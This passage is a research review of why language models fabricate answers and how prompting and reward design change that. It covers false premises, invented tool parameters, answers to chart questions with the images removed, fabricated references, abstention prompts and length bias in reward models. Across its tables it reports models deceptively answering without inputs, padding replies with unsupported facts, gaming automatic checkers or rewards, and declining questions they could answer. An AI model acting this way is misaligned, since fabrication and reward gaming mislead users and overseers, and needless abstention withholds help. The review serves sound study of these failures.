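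Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared models as speakers, which answer a question, and as judges, which assess another speaker's answer. They used two sets of German prompts on political subjects. A speaker succeeded if it rejected the prompt's false presupposition. A judge saw the prompt, the false presupposition and a model's answer, and had to say whether the answer accepted the presupposition, rejected it or was unclear.

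| Model | Scenarios: speaker | Scenarios: judge | Claims: speaker | Claims: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 33% | 10% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 78% | 38% | 63% |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that models tend to do better as judges than as speakers. But a judge picking among the three labels at random would be right about a third of the time, so Mistral's scores show little or no skill. The judges' task was also easier, because the prompt pointed out the presupposition, which a speaker has to find.

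On the second set, GPT-4o had rejected the presupposition in 61% of the cases it later judged correctly and 5% of those it judged wrongly. Together with its overall score as a judge, these figures imply that about two-fifths of its failures to reject a presupposition were on items it judged correctly, and the rest were on items it judged wrongly. GPT-4o may therefore fail more often because it doesn't recognise the problem than because it doesn't act on it, though both seem to occur.

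Models of similar size can also differ widely in how often they invent answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 such questions, including some about things that don't exist, to a model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1%, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model, 13% for a Llama model and 7% for a Ministral model.

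Accepting premises is still a sensible default, because most people who ask a question have their basic facts right. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods for making models reject false premises. They consistently made models worse at answering questions with true premises, mainly because a fact-checking step rejected premises it couldn't verify. Overall accuracy fell on a realistic mix of questions.

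### Blanks that a model has to fill

A model that uses software tools often has to supply a value for every parameter, such as a date or a location. Phare also tested what models do when the user leaves one out. In one of Dora's examples, a tool needs a first name, a surname and an age, but the user gives only the name, so the model should ask for the age. Le Jeune and colleagues found that leaving out a parameter reduced accuracy more than adding irrelevant information or requiring a conversion, because models tended to invent the missing value and call the tool anyway. In Phare's second round, Berenstein found little progress except in Google's Gemini models, which had started low.

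An invented value can look precise. When a user asked for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, one model gave the search tool coordinates about 260 kilometres away. The user had named the town, so the model failed at converting the name to coordinates rather than at handling a missing parameter, and it may have recalled the location incorrectly. But the tool would search the wrong area without any sign of an error.

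Missing images provide a clearer test, because a model can't remember a chart it has never received. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured how often its models answered anyway, which it calls the deception rate. The first two figures below come from the GPT-5 system card, and the others come from *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). All the GPT models are the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

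| Model | Output requirements | Answered without the image |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not specified | 87% |
| GPT-5 | Not specified | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Strict | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Lenient | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Strict | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Lenient | 54% |

Between o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI added training tasks that were impossible to complete, some with important content removed from the request, and rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't do them. Other changes between the two models may have contributed to the improvement, but the training closely resembled the test.

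GPT-5.2 then did much worse than GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of this to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of saying that it had no image. Such a format requires an answer and rules out saying that the image is missing. The strict format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 but added about 35 percentage points to GPT-5.2's rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 still answered more than half the questions under lenient requirements. In ordinary use, OpenAI found that the overall rate of deception fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2.

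A model can write longer replies without asking for the details it lacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's answers to health questions averaged 3,311 characters, up from 2,676 for GPT-5.2. But it asked for context much less often, and it was worse at asking when information might be missing.

### Padding a short reply

In medicine, models have also added unrequested details. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) gave four models 163 physicians' replies to prostate cancer patients and asked them to make the replies more empathetic without changing their meaning. One model added that a bicycle seat with more cushioning could help. For replies under 200 characters, the average number of medical facts in the edited versions ranged from 1.45 times the original (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 1.9 times (Qwen3). For replies over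 600 characters, the edited versions contained about as many medical facts as the originals.

About 35% of the facts in Mistral's edits of short replies had no support in the original, compared with 12% for long ones. For Gemini, the share stayed between 5% and 10% at every length. Unsupported facts weren't necessarily false, but two urologists found possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32 of the 163 edits by a Llama model.

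Luo and colleagues suggest that models treat a short reply as incomplete and try to fill in what is missing. Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. If a model adds two facts to every reply, whatever its length, a reply that had two facts will double in content, while one that had twenty will grow by only 10%.

These replies did not require the models to supply any particular fact. The source was short, but the models were free to write more, so their additions are more like those in long biographies than like the invented parameters. The request for warmth also seems to have encouraged the additions. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini for "extreme" empathy, the average ratio of edited to original facts rose from 1.45 to 2.41, and the share of unsupported facts rose from 9% to 22%.

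### How the explanations account for these results

Scoring rules are a good explanation for why models make up answers when values or images are missing. If a grader accepts only an integer, "There is no image" earns no credit, so a model trained on such tests could learn to guess a number. Scoring rules explain Phare's result less directly, because a question about an invented event has no correct answer to guess. Asking for an answer "in a few words" might make a question look more like a test item and so bring out a habit of guessing, but nobody seems to have tested this.

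A model strictly indifferent to truth should let a false claim stand whether or not it appears inside a task. GPT-5.1 was more likely to correct a false claim stated on its own than one inside a task. Indifference to truth could still explain this difference, because in written text a bare false claim is usually followed by a correction, and a work request by finished work. The model may be producing the usual continuation in both cases.

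Models' misjudgment of what they know explains why they accept obscure premises. It doesn't explain as well why GPT-5.2 fabricated more often when only the output requirements changed, because the new format gave the model no new information about whether it had an image.

Pressure to be informative can explain the effects of brevity and strict formats only if it is pressure to supply the particular item requested. A general preference for new information would favour correcting the user, since "I can't see an image" is new information to someone who thinks they attached one. Pressure to supply the requested item is closer to following instructions than to Grice's maxim of Quantity, because an integer unconnected to a chart doesn't help someone who wants to understand the chart.

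## Whether the option to abstain removes fabrication

If models fabricate because they are expected to answer, accepting "I don't know" should reduce fabrication, mainly on questions whose answers they don't know. Ackerman and Goldsmith's students often chose that option, but the answers they did give were hardly more accurate, because they were confident in many wrong ones. Developers can offer models the option in a prompt or train them to use it.

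### Permission, payoffs and norms

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. One prompt asked only for an answer. Another told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. The third, I-CALM, asked the model to state its confidence and offered 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also listed five principles, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence", which is close to Grice's second maxim of Quality. The points appeared only in the prompt and were not used to train the models.

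Under the second and third prompts, a model that declined to answer then had to give its best guess, which showed whether it had held back a right or wrong answer. The table converts the published rates into results per 100 questions, so some rows don't add up exactly.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to decline | 23 | 6 | 71 |
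| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to decline | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to decline | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

Permission to abstain alone removed most of GPT-5 mini's errors, but it also halved the number of right answers. Judging by the best guesses, the model would have been right on about 26 of the 71 questions it declined. Under I-CALM, it would have been right on about 9 of the 44 it declined. So it abstained mainly on questions it couldn't answer. Zong and colleagues also found that their additions to the prompt reduced errors more on questions about little-known subjects.

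The other two models responded differently. Llama declined everything when given permission to decline. Gemini's results were almost the same with the elaborate prompt as with the simple one.

The models also didn't follow the payoffs closely. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which beats the 0.4 points for abstaining only when p is above 70%. But under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini was right on 65% of the questions it answered, Gemini on 68% and Llama on 49%, so all three would have earned more points by always abstaining.

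More extreme payoffs made this clearer. Using a version of the prompt without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's penalty for an error from 1 point to 100. The model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but it still answered about 69% of the questions, and 42% of those answers were wrong, as before. When they instead raised the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40, declining always scored higher than answering, yet their figures imply that the model still answered about 43% of the questions. GPT-5 mini seems to have taken the payoffs as a loose hint to be careful rather than using them to calculate when to answer. That is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics, which rely on models adjusting to a stated penalty.

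Without the principles, GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions instead of 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 42%. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles helped more than adding a reward for declining. This fits the idea that models have learned the demand for information better than the demand for evidence, since reminding them of the demand for evidence made them more careful. But a model indifferent to truth might also become more careful, because cautious writing usually follows talk of humility and responsibility.

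### When "Unknown" is one of the choices

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 computer-generated logic problems. Each problem listed premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and the premises always determined the answer. Ling and colleagues then added "Unknown" as a third choice.

| Model | Right without "Unknown" | Right with it | Chose "Unknown" | Right, of true/false answers given |
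|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |

The models did much the same when the third choice was a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". On a second set of logic problems, written by people, adding "Unknown" lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points. On multiple-choice tests with four options, it lowered accuracy by about four points at most.

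Ling and colleagues then repeated the problems that the models had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

Their results with random words support only the weaker conclusion that a model can infer what a third choice is for, whatever its label. Doubt may still play a part in choosing it. A model that knew the answer to a third of these problems and guessed at the rest would get 67% right, so most of the abstentions could reflect real doubt. Doubt would also explain why 88% of Gemini's remaining answers were right (last column of the table), when only about 76.5% would have been if it had chosen "Unknown" at random. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems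 that the premises actually left open.

Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a model abstains only when it is uncertain. With the premises and conclusion unchanged, adding a third choice led Gemini to abstain on many problems it could solve. An abstention rate therefore depends on the form of the question as well as on what the model knows.

"Unknown" is also ambiguous in a logic problem. It can mean either that the model can't work out the answer or that the premises don't determine it. When Ling and colleagues asked the models which meaning applied, they answered with the second in 95% to 100% of cases. If those explanations are accurate, the abstentions were false claims about the premises, so they were errors rather than admissions of uncertainty.

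### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can change a model's behaviour more reliably than prompting can. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and r for declining, where r was a value they varied. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

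| Reward for declining (r) | Answering pays above | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / declined | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Both models responded strongly to the reward for declining. At −0.5, neither model ever declined, and even a blind guess among four options scores as well on average as declining. At 0.3, Granite declined every question. That makes sense for a model that is right less than half the time and can't tell which of its answers are right, since always declining earns 0.3 per question and always answering earns slightly less than zero.

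Before this training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen3-4B answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. Training with the highest reward cut wrong answers to 10.3%, but it also cut correct answers to 48.0%, a loss of almost one correct answer for every error avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this change is too large to be due to chance.

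The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite had declined only 0.03% of them before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and after training with the reward the model declined none. Its errors fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it solved more problems.

Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to abstain before rewarding it. They used training examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After both steps, the model declined 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. That was 8 fewer errors per 100 problems than the version that never declined, but also 31 fewer right answers. The two runs used different rewards for declining, so the comparison is rough, but the second model had evidently learned to decline without learning when it should. Teaching it to decline the problems it had previously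 got wrong worked even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recover from this training because about 60% of the examples said "I don't know".

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded abstention less directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on real users' requests and had a larger model compare each reply with documents from the web. A reply received a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted the documents and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it received the same reward as a correct answer.

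On its own, this reward would favour a model that never answered. Chen and colleagues prevented that with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. In one test with a weak penalty, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative replies. The accuracy reward did not encourage informative replies, so the tendency to give them had to come from the model's original behaviour.

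On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, and the model declined to answer 55.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that right answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions, so the model avoided roughly 18 errors for each right answer it lost. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it avoided about five errors for each right answer lost.

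Much of the difference from Jha and colleagues' result comes from how often a guess would have been right. Qwen3-8B could answer few of the PopQA questions correctly, so it could lose few right answers by declining. Qwen3-4B was right on two-thirds of the medical questions, so it was bound to lose many right answers by declining 41% of them.

When Chen and colleagues required the model to answer every PopQA question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. The training had changed when the model chose to answer without changing how much it knew. But the model still often answered when it should have abstained, because about 60% of the answers it chose to give on PopQA were wrong.

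The model also learned to leave claims out of longer texts. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model could already have left out most of its false claims and kept the true ones, but it didn't do so until training rewarded it.

### AA-Omniscience a year later

Every model tested on AA-Omniscience is instructed to answer only if confident, so the scores show how models behave when given the same permission to abstain. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement reports as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The next lowest rate was 48%, shared by two other Anthropic models.

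At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of 2025 because, in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that it had published or that most models could answer, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

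The change of questions matters a great deal for a cautious model. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had reported a rate of 15% for the same model on the old set. One possible reason is that a model that seldom guesses makes few real errors, so mistakes in the answer key account for a large share of its apparent errors. Even on the old questions, its 15% was well below the previous year's best score.

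Argon was more cautious than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but gave fewer right answers. On the old questions, Argon got 50% right, while Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%. Per 100 questions, that is about 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong for Argon, against 63 right and 19 wrong for Astra. The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives Argon 42 and Astra 43. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. Argon may simply know less than Astra, so the gap in right answers doesn't show how many Argon lost by abstaining.

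Other leading models still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new questions, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Permission to abstain evidently does little to reduce fabrication if training hasn't taught a model to use it.

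Developers now have some incentive to provide that training. In the firm's overall index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. For a model with Argon's September scores, an extra guess would raise the index only if it had at least a 54% chance of being right, whereas any guess would help if only accuracy counted.

### References that models rarely decline to give

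In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which fabrication is easy to check. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked models to supply the missing reference in full, without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes.

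Models fabricated 55.4% of 24,518 responses and declined in only 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%. Every other model declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

The models often had good reason to decline. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication, so the request had a false premise, although a real paper might still have supported the passage. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication and usually invented a different one.

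Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses. But 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Opus 4.8 gave a real paper's title in about 38% of its responses, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 gave one, with a working identifier, in 77.6%. If Opus 4.8 can recall as many papers as Opus 4.6, it withheld about 40 real references per 100 requests to avoid at most 12 fabrications. That may overstate the loss, because Topaz and colleagues didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, and a model may be right to decline when it can't tell which paper belongs there.

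Models could also have abstained from part of a reference by giving only the first author followed by "et al.", but they seldom did. Topaz and colleagues would have accepted this form, which is common in print. When a reference named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the others. However, the prompt had asked for a complete reference, and the models had no information about how the researchers would mark the answers.

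### What abstention can distinguish

All four explanations predict that rewarding abstention will reduce fabrication. If models guess because of scoring rules, a different rule should make them guess less. If they are under pressure to be informative, the reward offsets it. A model that misjudges its knowledge can learn to answer only when it is more confident, even if its confidence remains a poor guide. A model indifferent to truth can learn, as it would any other pattern, that "I don't know" usually follows questions about obscure subjects. The fall in Qwen3-4B's errors therefore doesn't favour any one explanation over the others.

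Changing the prompt is more revealing because it leaves the model's knowledge and training unchanged. Permission to decline raised the accuracy of GPT-5 mini's answers from 47% to 78%, while the same option barely helped Ackerman and Goldsmith's students. The tasks were very different, but GPT-5 mini could evidently identify many of its weak answers and had been giving them anyway. Misjudging what it knew can't be the main reason for those errors, but it remains a good explanation for errors that persist despite both permission to decline and a penalty, such as the 20 per 100 that GPT-5 mini still made under I-CALM.

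That leaves scoring rules and conversational norms, which both predict that a model will give low-confidence answers. These experiments can't separate the two explanations because they varied the value of declining but not what the listener already knew. The short-answer tests also didn't offer the choice between a precise and a coarse answer that Goldsmith and colleagues gave people. A model answering a PopQA question had to name something specific or say that it didn't know, so the test can't distinguish a model that avoids vague answers from one that only avoids saying "I don't know".

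## Whether training that rewards length and detail causes fabrication

Rewarding "I don't know" reduces the pressure to be informative, while rewarding length or detail increases it. Experiments that change only the reward are closer to a causal test than comparisons of finished models, which differ in many ways at once.

### How a reward model comes to favour length

A reward model scores replies, and developers adjust it until its scores predict which of two replies people choose. The usual formula is:

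chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people chose the longer reply in 60% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only length would fit these choices best by scoring the longer reply about 0.4 higher. People may have chosen each longer reply for a better reason, such as a clearer explanation, but a network can detect length more easily than truth. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, and an extra paragraph raises the score whether it is true or invented.

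*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a reward model trained on preferences for helpful and harmless replies to score 4,000 outputs, and longer outputs tended to score higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that, in three settings, reward rose during training largely because replies got longer. When they rewarded only length, they reproduced most of the improvement that human feedback usually brings over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the bias toward length mainly to reward models, which learn it from the preference data.

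*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes length bias to spurious correlations in that data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether the link is spurious, because people often prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, cite an analysis by Hu, Song and others in which longer replies won comparisons mainly because they carried more information. If that is right, part of length bias is a preference for informative replies. But that analysis measured information by entropy, which can be as high for a surprising claim that is false as for one that is true. Borisov and colleagues also cite Chiang and Lee, who found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right.

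### Longer replies and more claims

Borisov and colleagues measured how wordy chatbots had become by the end of 2025. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short reply, paired each with a minimal sufficient answer, and counted how many characters each of 76 models added beyond that answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy, typically adding about 23 characters. GPT-5.2 was ninth least wordy, adding 87. Newer models tended to be wordier, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21).

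Sixty of the prompts, such as the single word "help" or a row of smileys, contained almost no information. A good reply asks what the user wants, but several models wrote at length instead. GPT-5.2 typically added 190 characters to these replies, compared with 50 to its answers to factual questions. Borisov and colleagues think this habit comes from post-training, though they didn't compare models before and after it. The extra text can be true. When asked for the largest planet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added correct facts about Jupiter.

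The research group Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites Epoch's estimates that they grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Much of a reasoning model's output is reasoning that comes before the answer, so the answers themselves may have grown much less.

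In its April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall than the earlier o1, and therefore more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. The table gives results per 100 questions on PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, assuming that both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all questions.

| Test | o1: right / wrong | o3: right / wrong |
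|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | 47 / 16 | 59 / 33 |
| SimpleQA | 47 / 44 | 49 / 51 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. About 75% of o1's answers were right, compared with about 41% of the 29 additional answers from o3. One would expect this if o3 had a lower threshold for answering. The figures don't show that o3 learned this from a reward for making claims, because the two models' training may have differed in many ways. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

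Other reasoning models don't all follow this pattern. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared two of them with similar non-reasoning models on questions that call for long answers. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 32B (27.3 against 21.9), but its factual precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%). DeepSeek-R1 was also less precise than DeepSeek-V3, but it gave fewer supported claims.

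### Rewarding supported detail

Chen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards that they could vary. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. If F of the T claims were supported, the full reward was:

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model.

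| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and weak detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance and weak detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, relevance and strong detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

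Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points. With the strong detail reward, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model and fewer unsupported ones, and its precision was still 22 points higher.

Compared with training on precision and relevance alone, the strong detail reward (last row) added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones per answer. This means 29% of the additional claims were unsupported, similar to the 27% in answers from the version trained without the detail reward. A reader would therefore see more unsupported claims in each answer, but any given claim would be about as reliable.

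Relevance suffered more. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. In Grice's terms, the reply satisfies Quality but breaks Relation. The model could produce a detailed and accurate reply with little information about Wildes, and the low win rates suggest that it often gave similar replies.

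Chen and colleagues used similar automatic checkers for training and final evaluation, and did not have people check the results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to produce answers that pass the checkers, rather than from greater accuracy.

### Rewarding claims whether or not they are true

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, got a much worse result from rewarding the number of claims. They trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 if every claim in an answer was supported and 0 otherwise. The models often learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers.

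To discourage this, Wang and colleagues subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers that gave little information. The models still said much less than before. Qwen3-4B's biographies shrank from 16.6 claims to 8.0 on average, partly because the model declined to write roughly 30% of them. This was an improvement for the reader, because the published rates imply that supported claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1 per biography while unsupported ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. On LongFact, where about 90% of the model's claims were already right, the same training removed about six supported claims and two unsupported ones per answer.

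Wang and colleagues then tried rewarding answers for the number of claims they made relative to the original model's answers, without checking whether the claims were true. Answers became longer, but they were the least accurate of the variants compared on all three tests. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, again ignoring accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the original answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred shorter answers.

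### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues counted only supported claims in their detail reward, while Wang and colleagues counted all claims. They also treated errors differently in their accuracy rewards.

Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the model could add one more. Under Chen and colleagues' precision reward, adding a supported claim raises the score from 30/41 to 31/42, a gain of 0.006. Adding an unsupported claim lowers the score to 30/42, a loss of 0.017. The claim is worth adding only if it has at least a 73% chance of being supported. The strong detail reward adds 0.003 to the gain, which lowers the threshold to 65%. A model trained this way should include somewhat less certain claims, but it should still leave out the claims least likely to be supported.

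Under the all-or-nothing reward, the same answer has already failed, so an eleventh unsupported claim does not lower the reward. If each claim also adds to the reward, the model should include every claim it can produce, however doubtful. Wang and colleagues seem to have combined the two rewards this way.

The training method makes this more likely. For each question, the model writes several answers, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group contains an error, they all get zero for accuracy, so the one with the most claims scores highest and is reinforced. Before training, only 5% of Qwen3-4B's biographies and 1% of MiMo's were free of errors, so groups in which every answer had an error were probably common for obscure subjects.

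The formulas may also explain why an accuracy reward shortened answers in one study but not in the other. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, an answer with a single supported claim and nothing else earns 1/2, an answer with ten earns 10/11, and a refusal earns 0. Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also lowers the reward most for very short answers. Under Wang and colleagues' reward, one supported claim earns as much as ten.

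Some of the difference may come from how the two teams measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues report the share of claims that are supported, while Wang and colleagues' main measure is the share of answers with no errors. If Wang and colleagues used this measure to compare their rewards, longer answers would have scored worse even if each claim was just as reliable.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward for the number of claims and measured precision, the share of claims that were supported. Rewarding precision raised it from 48.7% to 57.6% in biographies written by a 14-billion-parameter model, and adding a reward for the number of claims lowered it to 53.9%. On LongFact, the added reward lowered precision from 78.0% to 75.7%, while the number of supported claims rose by more than half. The reward for making more claims therefore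 caused a limited loss of precision when each unsupported claim also lowered the reward.

### Removing the weakest claims

Developers can also train a model to leave out the claims to which it assigns the lowest confidence. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral 7B to do this, with the user choosing a level of accuracy, such as 90%. They had Mistral write biographies, which GPT-4 split into separate claims. They then asked Mistral whether each claim was true and took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They removed the claims with the lowest confidence one at a time until enough of the rest were correct, and GPT-4 turned the remaining claims back into prose. Finally, they trained Mistral on the shortened biographies, each paired with the accuracy level it was meant to reach.

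The table shows how many biographies of 183 new people reached each level.

| Level requested | Original model, no request | Original model, with request | Trained model, with request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Asking the original model for accuracy did not help. After training, almost a quarter of the biographies were entirely correct when the user asked for full accuracy. But the model met a 100% accuracy target more often than an 80% target, although the lower target is easier. It had learned to be stricter when asked for certainty, but not to meet a specific level of accuracy.

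Gong and colleagues report that the trained model also gave slightly more information at the same accuracy. This claim is hard to assess because they define informativeness in one place as the number of supported facts and in another as the number of all facts, right or wrong. Their method also only removes facts, so if the model is uncertain about a year of birth, the training example omits it, whereas a speaker following Grice might give the decade.

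### Rewarding the information a question calls for

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward relevant detail without counting claims. For each question, two language models listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists into a rubric. An answer earned 0.8 for covering all the required points, after which optional points could add at most 0.2 more. An answer to a question about Leon Wildes, for example, could no longer earn more by adding facts about immigration law.

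They compared five rewards, and the results for Qwen3-4B on four of them are below. "Support" is the all-or-nothing reward for having no unsupported claims. The second reward is adapted from Chen and colleagues, with "Support" in place of precision.

| Reward | Answers with every claim supported | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
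| Support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, number of supported claims, preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Support, rubric, preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Rubric | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Rewarding support alone made answers safer but less complete. It also harmed unrelated work. A judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed rival's 10.8% of the time, down from 20.8%. Combining support with the rubric and a small reward for being preferred improved both support and coverage. Only training with this combined reward improved on the original model in both factual questions and the other tasks, and it did so for Qwen3-4B and a second model based on Llama 8B.

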